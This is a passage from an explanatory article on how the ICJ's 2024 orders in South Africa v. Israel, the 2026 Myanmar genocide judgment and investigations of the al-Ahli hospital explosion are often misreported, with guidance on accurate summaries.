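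Several lawyers and judges have argued that the plausibility test also involves the alleged conduct. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Israel, South Africa and the Power of Genocide* treats the test as covering both the applicant's rights and the alleged breach of them. Judge Bhandari, one of the majority, listed the "relevance of conduct for plausibility finding" among his points in *Declaration of Judge Bhandari* (2024). According to Völkerrechtsblog, Judge Greenwood asked in an older case for "something more than assertion but less than proof", meaning a reasonable possibility that the right exists in law and will be found to apply to the applicant's case. Whether the right will be found to apply is hard to judge without looking at what happened.

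Judge Nolte took a stricter view. According to JUSTICE, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, he held that a plausible showing of genocidal intent was "indispensable" even at this stage, and he was not persuaded that South Africa had made one for the military operation as such. He still voted for the measures because, Galand and Muller write, he thought statements by Israeli political and military leaders created a real and imminent risk to Palestinians' rights under the Convention. Barak went further and disagreed with the Court's whole approach to plausibility, particularly on intent.

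Before the order, the two sides had argued almost the opposite. At the January hearings, Israel told the judges that declaring the claimed rights plausible was "insufficient", and that they also had to consider the facts and the possible breach. South Africa argued that its rights were plausible because they were "grounded in a possible interpretation" of the Convention, although it also offered evidence of intent. A demanding test helps the respondent before the judges rule, because the applicant may fail it. Once the applicant has passed, the same test makes the order look more damaging, so the respondent's supporters have reason to play down how demanding the test was.

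After two years of argument, a law review article, *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026), still finds it uncertain how, or even whether, applicants must show a plausible breach. It also concludes that the Court has found the standard satisfied without any explicit finding on intent.

A short, accurate report would state that in January 2024 the Court found that Palestinians in Gaza had a plausible right to protection from genocide, and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to that right. "The Court found genocide plausible" adds a conclusion that the judges did not state, while "the Court only found that Palestinians have rights" omits the risk, without which the Court would not have issued an order. A model's training data probably contains the first version more often than Donoghue's correction, because that version had circulated for three months before she corrected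 it and appeared in sources that people normally trust.

### The wording of the Rafah measure

The May order requires Israel to "immediately halt its military offensive, and any other action in the Rafah Governorate". A clause beginning "which may inflict" follows, and it refers to conditions of life that could physically destroy the Palestinian group in Gaza in whole or in part.

The dispute is about what that last clause qualifies. If it applies only to "any other action", Israel had to stop the offensive outright. If it also applies to the offensive, Israel had to stop only operations that might create such conditions. The 2022 order to Russia had no similar clause.

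South Africa took the broad view. Zane Dangor, the top official at its foreign ministry, told Daily Maverick (2024) that the Court had "essentially ordered Israel to halt its operations in the Rafah area", and called this the first explicit order to halt military action in any part of Gaza. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, held that the same words did not require a total cessation of fighting, "not even in Rafah". *Did the ICJ act ultra vires?*, a law journal article, describes the measure as both the strongest and the most ambiguous of those the Court ordered.

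The judges who voted for the measure did not clear this up. Judge Tladi wrote that the Court had explicitly ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, and that the word "offensive" left room for legitimate defensive action to repel specific attacks. In a declaration published by the ICJ (2024), Judge Aurescu wrote that the Court should have clarified the measure. In his view, it did not affect Israel's right to protect its civilians and free hostages, provided that its actions were necessary and proportionate. Aurescu's reading would therefore allow a necessary and proportionate raid to free hostages, but it is less clear that Tladi's would, since such a raid does not repel an attack.

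Advocates on both sides used these two declarations to support their positions. The Zionist Federation of Australia's *ICJ May 24 order factsheet* quotes both judges on what Israel could still do. The Electronic Intifada's *World Court orders halt to Israeli offensive in Rafah* quotes the same passages and adds that Aurescu regretted that the order included no measure on carrying out a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

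The disagreement was narrower in practice than the wording suggests, because the judges had already found that the offensive, as Israel was then conducting it, posed a further risk of irreparable harm. Even on the restrictive reading, Israel could not continue the offensive as before, and the open question was whether it could continue in some other way. But the judges did not order a ceasefire across Gaza, which South Africa had requested at the hearing along with a full withdrawal. A model asked whether the ICJ ordered Israel to stop the war should answer no, then quote the Rafah measure and explain that the judges differed over what it allowed.

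### The case since 2024

The ICJ (2024) gave each side nine months for its first full written argument. South Africa filed its Memorial on 28 October 2024. Israel's Counter-Memorial was due on 28 July 2025, but Israel asked for six more months, citing problems with South Africa's evidence, the number of states trying to intervene, and the work of taking part in separate advisory proceedings. South Africa objected that no delay in a genocide case was justifiable while people in Gaza were suffering. The ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2025) extended the deadline to 12 January 2026, and the judges later extended it to 12 March.

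Israel filed on that last day, a Thursday, according to the South African Presidency's *South Africa notes Israel’s response filing to the ICJ* (2026). *Israel rejects South Africa’s ‘blood libel’ genocide case*, from the American Jewish news agency JNS, says Israel filed on a Saturday. The document is confidential, so its contents are known only through public statements. Israel's Foreign Ministry said that the Court lacks jurisdiction and should dismiss the case. Gilad Noam, a deputy attorney general who had represented Israel at the hearings, wrote that Israel's aims had always been to eliminate Hamas's military and governing capabilities and to bring back the hostages.

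In *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* (2026), the South African Presidency answers that self-defence is no defence to genocide. This is legally sound, but it addresses only part of what Noam wrote. Israel's stated aims also bear on intent, because the Court infers genocidal intent from conduct only when no other inference is reasonable. On intent, South Africa argued in January 2024 that an intention to destroy Hamas does not rule out an intention to destroy Palestinians as a group.

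Israel objected to the Court's jurisdiction more than three months after South Africa filed its Memorial. If it had objected sooner, the judges would have paused work on the merits to decide jurisdiction first. Instead, South Africa will respond to the objection in its Reply, along with Israel's other arguments. The Court could therefore conclude, after many years, that it has no jurisdiction, and never decide whether Israel committed genocide. It could also find that Israel violated the Convention without committing genocide, for example by failing to punish incitement, which South Africa has also alleged.

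On 21 May 2026 the Court set 22 November 2027 as the deadline for South Africa's Reply and 22 May 2029 for Israel's Rejoinder. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case* reports that South Africa asked for this second round, citing the complexity of the case, the length of Israel's filing and the new objections. Israel considered the round unnecessary but wanted equal time if South Africa got 18 months. The South African Presidency notes that the parties have filed a Reply and a Rejoinder in every previous case under the Convention. Still, South Africa was asking for a much longer delay than Israel's in 2025, which it had opposed.

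South Africa argues that Israel is disobeying the orders. On 25 August 2026 it sent a dossier to the committee of judges that monitors provisional measures, under a rule requiring the committee to examine information from the parties. In *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel's non-compliance* (2026), South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, asserts that Israel "has not complied". The ministry had already sent similar dossiers to the Security Council in 2024 and 2025. The dossier is evidence from one party, and submitting it does not produce a finding or a fourth order, though the committee can recommend options to the Court. Israel maintains that it has always upheld its obligations under the Convention. The three orders remain binding while the case continues (Mail & Guardian, 2026).

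### What other bodies have concluded

In September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a question the Court has not decided. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, had set up the commission of three independent experts in 2021 to investigate violations of international law in Israel and the occupied Palestinian territory. The commission found that Israel had committed four of the five acts that the Convention lists, the same four that the Court had ordered it in January 2024 to prevent. The Court had no part in the finding, and Israel rejected the report.

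The commission applied the Court's rule that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it established its facts on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than the "fully conclusive" evidence the Court requires. It heard no defence from Israel, which refused to cooperate, and its findings are not binding. Its report may still matter in The Hague, because South Africa can now cite it. Galand and Muller observe that in January 2024 the judges had no UN investigation of Gaza to draw on, whereas they had relied heavily on one when they ordered provisional measures in the Myanmar case.

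Since South Africa filed its case, the ICJ has given two advisory opinions about Israel, which people often mistake for rulings in the case. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body. It has legal authority but does not bind states as a judgment does. In July 2024 the Court concluded that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. The General Assembly had asked for this opinion in December 2022, before the war, and the judges did not consider Israel's conduct in Gaza after the attack of 7 October 2023. In October 2025 the Court gave its opinion on Israel's duties towards the United Nations and other aid providers, concluding that Israel must allow and facilitate relief. Neither opinion decided whether Israel had committed genocide.

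| Body | Standard | Legal force | On genocide in Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, orders of 2024 | Plausible rights and an urgent risk | Binding on Israel | No finding |
| ICJ, opinion of July 2024 | Enough information to answer the question | Advisory | Not addressed |
| Commission of inquiry, September 2025 | Reasonable grounds | None | Israel committed it |
| ICJ, opinion of October 2025 | Enough information to answer the question | Advisory | Not decided |
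| ICJ, merits judgment, after May 2029 | Fully conclusive evidence | Binding on both parties | Pending |

In a March 2026 release about the genocide case, the South African Presidency noted that the ICJ had "confirmed" Israel's violations of international law. The Presidency meant the violations that maintain the occupation, but a hurried reader, or a model summarising the page, could take "confirmed" to cover genocide.

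Other states have taken positions in the case, but these are not court findings. *Don't hold your breath* (O'Regan, 2026) reports that 22 states had asked to take part by mid-March 2026. They can argue about what the Convention means, and much of their argument is about intent. Ireland proposed in January 2025 that a court could find intent where "a reasonable person would have foreseen" genocide as the likely result of a state's actions. The United States filed an 11-page declaration on 12 March 2026, the day Israel filed its Counter-Memorial. It also deals mainly with the definition of genocide and the standard of intent, and O'Regan describes it as an intervention on Israel's behalf.

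The judges may not admit the United States' declaration of intervention. The United States refused to accept Article IX when it joined the Genocide Convention, and the Court excluded it from the jurisdiction stage of Ukraine's case for that reason. Its new declaration concentrates on Article II, which gives it a better argument for admission than it had in that case. Whatever the judges decide, readers can learn from the statement "the United States has intervened" which side Washington supports, but not whether the Court agrees.

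### Two true sentences

"The International Court of Justice has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide" and "a UN body has found that Israel committed genocide" are both true. They sound contradictory partly because the Court is also a UN body.

Someone who hears only the first may think that no official investigation has reached a conclusion, or that Israel is under no orders in the meantime. Someone who hears only the second may think that a court has convicted Israel, or that the United Nations as a whole has taken this position, when the finding belongs to three experts working to a lower standard of proof. An answer that gives both needs only a little more room:

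> As of late 2026, the ICJ has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza and is very unlikely to do so before mid-2029. It has issued three binding orders, which require Israel, among other things, to prevent genocidal acts. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. The commission's findings are not binding, and Israel rejects them.

A model with a June 2025 training cutoff would get the first sentence of that answer roughly right, apart from the date. It would probably answer no if asked whether any UN commission had found genocide, even though its training data included a great deal about the war the commission was investigating.

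## Final judgments: Myanmar in November 2026 and what became of earlier interim orders

South Africa's case against Israel will continue for years, but the ICJ has now decided the merits of an older case under the same treaty. On 19 November 2026 it ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017.

Until that day, it was correct to say that the ICJ had never held a state responsible for committing genocide. The statement then became false, although the killings were nine years old. A model with a training cutoff in mid-2026 would probably still repeat it, and its training data might support it. As late as May 2026, Opinio Juris wrote that such a finding would be "a genuine jurisprudential rupture". People also cite the statement in discussions of Gaza to show how hard genocide is to prove, so the error can affect answers about that war too.

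### From the interim order to the judgment

The Gambia, which had no direct stake in the events, sued Myanmar in November 2019 on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. In January 2020 the judges unanimously ordered provisional measures, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). They found only that at least some of the alleged acts were "capable of falling within the provisions of the Convention", according to the text reprinted in The Business Standard's *Full judgement of UN court on Rohingya genocide*.

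Myanmar cited its own inquiry, part of which it had published that week. The inquiry conceded possible war crimes and serious human rights violations by the army and police but found no evidence of intent to destroy any community. Human rights groups called it a whitewash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘A great victory for the Rohingya’* (2020). From then on, Myanmar's main defence concerned intent.

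In 2022 the Court held that any state that has joined the Genocide Convention may sue over violations of it, even those that did not affect that state directly. Hearings on the merits followed in January 2026, with three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar.

### What the judges found

The votes below come from *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide that cites a paragraph of the judgment or the dissent for each statement.

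| Accusation against Myanmar | Finding | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Committed genocide | Yes | 9–6 |
| Failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks | Yes | 9–6 |
| Failed to punish those responsible | Yes | 11–4 |
| Failed to pass the laws that the Convention requires | Yes | 14–1 |
| Directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide | No | 14–1 |

The Gambia alleged four of the Convention's five kinds of genocidal act and proved three: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. It did not prove the fourth, inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy the group. According to *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel’s Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026), the evidence about restrictions on movement, food and medical care did not establish that those conditions could have killed a substantial part of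 the group over time.

The Court found that the army had organised a network of Facebook accounts to spread hostility towards the Rohingya, and it counted that hate speech as evidence of intent. It rejected only the separate accusation that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Someone who reads only that "the Court found no incitement" could wrongly conclude that the judges thought the army's propaganda was harmless or unproven.

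At least two judges who voted against the finding of genocide must have voted that Myanmar failed to punish it. These positions can be consistent because, as Akin explains, the duty to investigate begins when there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide or a related crime, such as incitement or conspiracy. A judge can find strong grounds for suspicion and still think nobody has proved the crime.

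The standard also differed for the civilians who joined the attacks. Outlook India reports that the Court could not conclusively establish that they had genocidal intent, but found that Myanmar knew or should have known of a serious risk of genocide and did not use the means it had to prevent it.

### The evidence

When the Court ruled on Srebrenica in 2007, an international criminal tribunal had already convicted people over the massacre. The judges in the Myanmar case had no such convictions and relied heavily on UN investigators' reports, which they considered together with witness evidence, satellite imagery and other documents.

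The IIMM, a UN body, gave both sides 40 witness statements, nine analytical reports and records of two meetings with military defectors. The IIMM says the judges gave considerable weight to the statements and six of the reports because its methods were demanding. The contents list of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) shows that the judges also weighed reports by the UN's earlier fact-finding mission, and that they examined the villages of Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu at length before turning to several others.

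Myanmar had denied investigators access and had failed to investigate properly itself. The judges therefore allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", so they could draw reasonable conclusions from gaps in the evidence that Myanmar had helped to create. Without such a rule, a government could defeat a genocide claim by closing the area to outsiders. Akin stresses that The Gambia still had to meet the same standard of proof.

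### Why intent to destroy was "the only reasonable inference"

Myanmar's account had a factual basis. The Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), an armed group, attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017, and the army began its "clearance operations" the same day. According to Aceris Law, the Court accepted that the attacks took place and that credible evidence implicated ARSA in violence against civilians.

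The judges could not settle the question of intent from the numbers either. Before August 2017, about 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine State, where the operations took place. By the estimate the Court accepted, soldiers killed at least 10,000 of them, or roughly one in eighty, while more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Those figures could also fit a campaign to drive people out. The judges had to infer the purpose of the violence from how it was carried out, and they considered three other explanations.

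The first was counterinsurgency. Soldiers had executed men and boys, committed widespread sexual violence, attacked babies and older children, burned one village after another and pursued people as they fled. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) quotes Yuji Iwasawa, the Court's president, saying such acts were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations". The army had also failed to distinguish civilians from alleged insurgents.

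The Court rejected collective punishment as an explanation because the violence went, in Iwasawa's words, "well beyond what would be required to punish the population". Regan reports in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that the Court gave particular weight to sexual violence, extreme violence against children and the attacks on people as they fled.

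Forced displacement was the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the army did drive the Rohingya out. The majority treated the way it did so as evidence of an intent to destroy, because the army attacked people who were already leaving, and an army that wants people to leave has little reason to do that. The authorities later cleared the burnt villages, built security installations and settled other communities on the land, which made it harder for the Rohingya to return and live there as a group.

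The judges rejected all three explanations because none of them accounted for the evidence as a whole. Genocidal intent need not be the only intent, so the judges did not have to rule out a military aim.

Six judges signed a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they considered forced displacement and collective punishment each a reasonable explanation for these violations. Akin reports that they objected to the majority's method because adding up discrimination, hate speech and other background diluted the requirement to exclude every reasonable alternative. According to Klamberg, both sides accepted that an army can have mixed aims but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He concludes that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that alternative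 excludes genocide.

### The dates and the word "first"

Human Rights Watch (2026) dates the genocide to the "2016-2017" clearance operations, but the Court's own statement, quoted in Hanson (2026), *World Court Finds Myanmar Violated Genocide Convention*, refers to "the 2017 'clearance operations'". The judgment's structure supports the narrower date. One chapter, on the events of 2016 to 2017, covers ARSA and the months before August 2017, and a separate chapter covers the clearance operations. Earlier military operations appear again among the factors that bear on intent. An answer should therefore say that the genocide the Court found took place in 2017 and describe the earlier operations as context.

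Claims that the ruling was a "first" also need care. In The New Arab's *What Myanmar genocide ruling at ICJ means for Israel-Gaza case*, Diana Buttu, a lawyer and former spokesperson for the Palestinian Authority, said this was "the first time we've had the ICJ find genocide". The Court had already found in 2007 that genocide was committed at Srebrenica. Regan's report for CNN calls Myanmar the first state that the Court has "held accountable" for genocide, which is also imprecise, because the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

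The main question in the 2007 case was whether Serbia was responsible for the actions of the killers, who belonged to the army of a breakaway Serb entity in Bosnia. Serbia had supported that army, but the judges found too little evidence that it had directed or controlled the massacre. They faulted Serbia for doing nothing to prevent the massacre, although it had influence over the perpetrators and should have known of the danger. In Myanmar the killers were the state's own soldiers, and the dispute was about their purpose.

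The accurate version takes one more phrase: Myanmar is the first state that the Court has held responsible for *committing* genocide.

### What the judgment did not settle

Myanmar rejected the ruling within a day. A spokeswoman for President Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, called it "unfair" because the judges had not been unanimous (Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026)). A split vote does not legally weaken a judgment, since the Court decides by majority and nobody can appeal. A model should report the rejection as Myanmar's position, and if it calls the finding "disputed", it should say who disputes it.

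China's foreign ministry accused the Court of exceeding its powers and interpreting the law too broadly, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *To było ludobójstwo. Jest reakcja władz po wyroku haskiego trybunału*. The Chinese judge had sided with Myanmar on all but one count. Bangladesh, which shelters about 1.2 million Rohingya refugees, welcomed the ruling and urged Myanmar to carry it out (Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling ‘Unfair’*). ARSA, whose attacks preceded the clearance operations, called the ruling an "important step towards justice".

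The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects and prosecute them where the evidence warrants it, change its laws, guarantee that the violations will not recur, and allow displaced Rohingya to return safely. Myanmar must also reunite families, return or replace lost property, and pay compensation for what it cannot restore. It has two years to report on these measures, and the Court will settle the amount of compensation later.

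Myanmar may not do any of this. Human Rights Watch points out that the Arakan Army, a rival armed group, now controls most of Rakhine State, so the government could not easily organise a return even if it wanted to. The Gambia can complain to the UN Security Council if Myanmar disobeys, but the Council has never used its power to enforce an ICJ judgment, and China has a veto there. It is true that the Court ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return, but that does not mean they are returning.

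### What it means for Gaza and Ukraine

The judges made no finding about Israel or Russia, and their decision binds neither country. But lawyers disagree about what it might imply for Gaza.

Yuval Shany, an Israeli professor of international law, thinks the ruling helps South Africa. He told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that the Court had moved from a narrow test to "a much broader, holistic evaluation" of the evidence, which makes outcomes less predictable and gives Israel's lawyers "reason to be apprehensive". In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) criticise the new approach for making genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Buttu welcomes the ruling and argues that officials' statements make intent clearer in Gaza than it was in Myanmar.

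The Canadian criminologist Mark Kersten, who believes Israel is committing genocide, says "the standard did not change". Mail & Guardian also reports that the Court kept the test of the only reasonable inference.

Both readings fit the judgment. The standard of proof is the same, but the judges held that an applicant need not first show a rigid or uniform pattern of conduct, and they let more kinds of evidence count towards intent. This gives South Africa more ways to prove intent. Israel also cannot defeat the claim just by proving that it was fighting Hamas, but South Africa must still show that Israel's military aims do not reasonably explain the evidence as a whole.

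The facts differ too. The Times of Israel's *Israel ‘should be concerned’ by Myanmar ICJ genocide ruling, legal experts say* points out that ARSA attacked with fewer than 100 firearms, whereas Hamas had tens of thousands of armed fighters. Israel cites its evacuation warnings and humanitarian zones as evidence that it tried to protect civilians. Judges who followed the reasoning in the Myanmar ruling would also ask where the evacuated people were sent, whether anyone attacked them on the way and what happened to their homes.

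The claim about conditions of life may matter more in Gaza than it did in Myanmar. Kersten expects the judges to examine it far more closely, and he points to fuel restrictions and the destruction of water plants. The Gambia's failure on this claim shows that South Africa has to prove the conditions were capable of killing a substantial part of the group.

The 9–6 vote is a poor basis for predicting the outcome in the Gaza case. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and some of the court's seats will come up for election before that case is decided.

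The ruling has less bearing on Ukraine's pending case against Russia, in which Ukraine is the party accused of genocide, but it does show what sort of evidence Russia's counter-claims would need. The December 2025 timetable for that case is out of date. Outlook India reports that the Court has moved the deadline for Ukraine's Reply to 8 March 2027 and for Russia's Rejoinder to 8 June 2028.

### Interim orders and how the cases ended

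Myanmar lost at the interim stage and again on the merits. Three earlier cases about wars or their aftermath, in which the Court also issued interim orders, are a reason for caution about predicting a final judgment from an interim one.

| Case | Interim order | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia v. Serbia | 1993: the state then called Yugoslavia must do everything in its power to prevent genocide | 2007: Serbia did not commit genocide, but failed to prevent and punish it at Srebrenica |
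| Georgia v. Russia | 2008: both states must refrain from racial discrimination in and around South Ossetia and Abkhazia | 2011: no jurisdiction |
| Ukraine v. Russia (terrorism financing and racial discrimination) | 2017: Russia must stop restricting Crimean Tatar institutions and make schooling in Ukrainian available; no measures on terrorism financing | January 2024: Russia violated both treaties, but only in limited respects; the Court rejected most of Ukraine's claims |
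| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 2020: Myanmar must prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence | 2026: Myanmar committed genocide |

Only The Gambia won on its main accusation. Georgia never got a ruling on its accusation, because the anti-discrimination treaty required it to try negotiating first and the judges found that it had not. The interim order in its case lapsed with that judgment.

An interim order can be a poor guide to the final judgment. In Ukraine's older case against Russia, the 2017 order matched the 2024 judgment on only one of three issues, schooling in Ukrainian. The Court had also ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars that Russia had banned. In 2024 it held that Ukraine had not proved the ban to be racial discrimination, though Russia had violated the interim order by keeping the ban in place. On terrorism financing, the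 Court refused interim measures in 2017, but in 2024 it found that Russia had violated the treaty on that subject by failing to investigate alleged financing.

Applicants had more success proving breaches of the interim orders than proving their main accusations. In all three cases that reached the merits, the Court found that the respondent had violated at least part of its interim order. Serbia had not done what it could to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, Russia had kept the Mejlis ban and aggravated the dispute by invading Ukraine, and Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence. A state can therefore win on the main accusation and still have broken a binding order.

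Four cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not a random sample. All four arose from war or mass violence, Russia was the respondent in two, and the sample leaves out pending cases. The Court first applied the plausibility test explicitly in 2009, so the earlier orders in the Bosnian and Georgian cases did not depend on the test in its present form.

An interim order is good evidence that the judges saw an urgent danger, but weak evidence about who will win. It also creates duties that a state can violate whatever the final result. If someone asks a model whether the 2024 orders mean that the Court will find Israel responsible for genocide, the model should answer that they don't. It should add that the Court ordered both Myanmar and Serbia to prevent genocide before reaching opposite conclusions about whether they had committed it.

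## Investigations and casualty counts that revised first reports

When the ICJ ruled on Myanmar, the judges relied on evidence that investigators had spent years collecting. Newspapers publish within an hour or two of an explosion, usually on the word of whichever side speaks first, and corrections follow over days, months or years. No outside investigator has publicly examined a fragment of the weapon that caused the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City in October 2023. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down in July 2014, by contrast, investigators had the wreckage, the bodies and years to study them.

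### The first hours after the explosion at al-Ahli

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, something exploded in the grounds of the hospital, where displaced families were sheltering. Gaza's Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, blamed an Israeli air strike. Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas. Islamic Jihad denied responsibility.

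Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) reconstructs the newspaper's live coverage, which first mentioned the explosion at 1:36 p.m. New York time, about an hour and a half after it happened. By 2:09 the lead headline was "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say". At 4:01 the editors removed "Israeli Strike" and added Israel's claim about a misfired rocket. By 4:28 they had replaced "strike" with "blast".

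Six days later the editors conceded in a note that their early coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify those claims. Michigan Public (2023) called the note an unusual concession. Every version of the headline had named its source, so a fact-checker could have defended each one as literally accurate. But a reader who remembers only "Israeli strike kills hundreds" would take a disputed claim as fact.

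Governments and international organisations were slower to correct themselves. In *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected*, Pompilio and Wittes (2023) list first statements about the explosion and find that almost nobody had revised one by 23 October. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the chair of the African Union had condemned an Israeli bombing. The UN Secretary-General had condemned a "strike" without naming anyone. Pompilio and Wittes object that the word implies intent, but that reading of the word is debatable, and six days is a short time to expect a retraction. Their list still matters for anyone using old web pages as evidence, because a newspaper rewrites its homepage many times a day, while a ministry's press release usually stays online as first issued.

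### What later analyses found at al-Ahli

Western intelligence agencies soon backed Israel's denial of responsibility. The next morning, American officials had "moderate confidence" that Israel was not responsible, according to Al-Monitor's *US intelligence suggests Israel did not bomb Gaza hospital* (2023). By 24 October they had "high confidence", according to FDD's *U.S. Intel Confident Israel Did Not Attack Gaza Hospital* (2023). French military intelligence thought on 20 October that a failed rocket was the likely cause, according to JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023). On 23 October, Britain's prime minister told Parliament much the same.

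The Canadian assessment was worded more carefully than most summaries of it. *Statement from the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces* (2023) expressed "a high degree of confidence" that Israel did not strike the hospital, but called an errant rocket from Gaza only "more likely". These are separate claims, and analysts can be surer of the first than of the second. The American assessment sent to Congress was less consistent. Its heading, as quoted by KTVZ, was "Israel Probably Did Not Bomb Gaza Strip Hospital", but the sentence below it dropped the "probably". All four governments are allies of Israel, and outsiders cannot check the classified part of their evidence.

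Journalists worked from public videos, and the most widely cited one turned out to be irrelevant. Al Jazeera's live broadcast showed a light rising over the skyline and bursting in mid-air, seconds before the hospital exploded. An Israeli military spokesman held up a still from it on CNN and the BBC as proof that a rocket had misfired. The Associated Press relied heavily on the same footage in an analysis published on 21 October. Within hours, an analyst on social media pointed to a second video of the same moment, filmed 38 miles away in the Israeli town of Bat Yam.

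Footage from two angles made it possible to locate the projectile. *Israeli Disinformation*, by Forensic Architecture, a research group that builds 3D models from footage, identifies it as an Israeli interceptor and places its burst 5 km up and 5.7 km from the hospital. An object falling freely from that height would take about 32 seconds to land, but the hospital exploded only eight seconds after the burst. The New York Times also concluded that the missile came from Israel, although it put the burst only two miles (3.2 km) from the hospital. Middle East Eye reports that the newspaper reached no conclusion about the cause of the explosion and thought a failed Palestinian rocket "remains plausible".

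The Associated Press withdrew the video, but Biesecker, in *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion*, still finds it most likely that a rocket from Gaza went astray. He cites three videos of Palestinian rockets launched towards the hospital seconds before the explosion, a post one minute after it in which Hamas's armed wing announced a barrage, and damage too slight for an Israeli air strike. This is reasonable evidence that Palestinian groups were firing in that direction and that no large bomb fell. It does not include footage of a rocket failing, which the withdrawn video had seemed to show.

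Human Rights Watch (2023) published the most detailed account of the munition that November:

- A video filmed 160 metres away had captured the sound of a motor, which rules out an artillery shell or an air-dropped bomb.
- The crater was about 90 cm long, 60 cm wide and 30 to 40 cm deep, much too small for a large bomb.
- The marks around it lacked the regular pattern left by warheads packed with ready-made fragments, such as those on some guided missiles that Israel often uses.

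Human Rights Watch concluded that an apparent rocket, of a type Palestinian armed groups commonly use, had hit the hospital grounds, and that a large air-dropped bomb was "highly unlikely". It did not say who had launched the rocket, so reporting that it found "a Palestinian rocket hit the hospital" slightly overstates its conclusion.

Forensic Architecture disputes the misfire theory. Israel and several news organisations attributed most of the damage to unburnt rocket fuel. Forensic Architecture tracked the 17 rockets visible in the barrage and found that all had stopped flaring about 4 km west of the hospital, which suggests that they had no fuel left to burn at the hospital. In Forensic Architecture's *When it stopped being a war*, Ghassan Abu-Sittah, a surgeon who was operating at al-Ahli that evening, says that most of the injuries he saw were fragment wounds rather than burns. A nurse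 at al-Shifa, the hospital that received the wounded, told Human Rights Watch that most of them had second- or third-degree burns. The accounts may differ because the two treated different patients.

The fuel argument is the best evidence against the usual explanation, but it depends on an expert whom Forensic Architecture does not name, and it covers only the rockets caught on camera. It also does not show that Israel fired. Forensic Architecture has itself become more cautious. Within a week of the explosion, Pompilio and Wittes wrote that the group thought the munition had probably come from the Israeli side. In its later investigation, Forensic Architecture calls what happened "inconclusive".

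Physical evidence is missing. Human Rights Watch cites a photograph of Gaza's bomb-disposal police working on the crater that evening, and a witness who said Interior Ministry employees took all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised to show the remnants to the world, but another later said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water", which is hard to believe, since substantial parts of a munition usually survive. Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator, suggests in NPR's *Questions still swirl around Al Ahli Arab Hospital blast in Gaza* (2023) that video alone may never be enough.

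Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, still classified the incident as "contested" when it last updated its page in October 2025, but noted that most investigations had found a Palestinian rocket the likely cause. An accurate answer should include both that most of the evidence points to a Palestinian rocket and that nobody has proved it.

### The death toll at al-Ahli

The Health Ministry first reported at least 200 dead, and within an hour the figure had risen to 500. Pompilio and Wittes cite a figure of 833 from Gaza's authorities. The ministry settled on 471 the next day, while the director of al-Shifa put the number closer to 250. Landay reported for Reuters that the American estimate was "probably at the low end of the 100 to 300 spectrum" and might change.

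Human Rights Watch could not corroborate the figure of 471 deaths. The figure seemed out of proportion to the visible damage, and the ministry had reported fewer people injured (342) than killed, although explosions usually injure more people than they kill. Photographs showed 65 to 75 bodies or body bags, but these may have included people killed elsewhere and certainly did not include everyone who died.

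Airwars looked for victims' names in relatives' posts and press interviews, and identified at least 63 people killed, as many as 27 of them children. The lower end of its range of 63 to 471 counts people for whom it found some individual trace, and the upper end is the highest toll it accepted from any source. The range is therefore not a statistical margin of error, and the true number could be almost anywhere within it.

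Airwars also matched 16 of the dead to entries in a casualty list that the ministry published on 26 October. So the ministry's list of individual deaths can be fairly reliable even if its total for one evening was not. The ministry uses different procedures for the two, producing a total within hours and a list over weeks.

### Flight MH17 from wreckage to judgment

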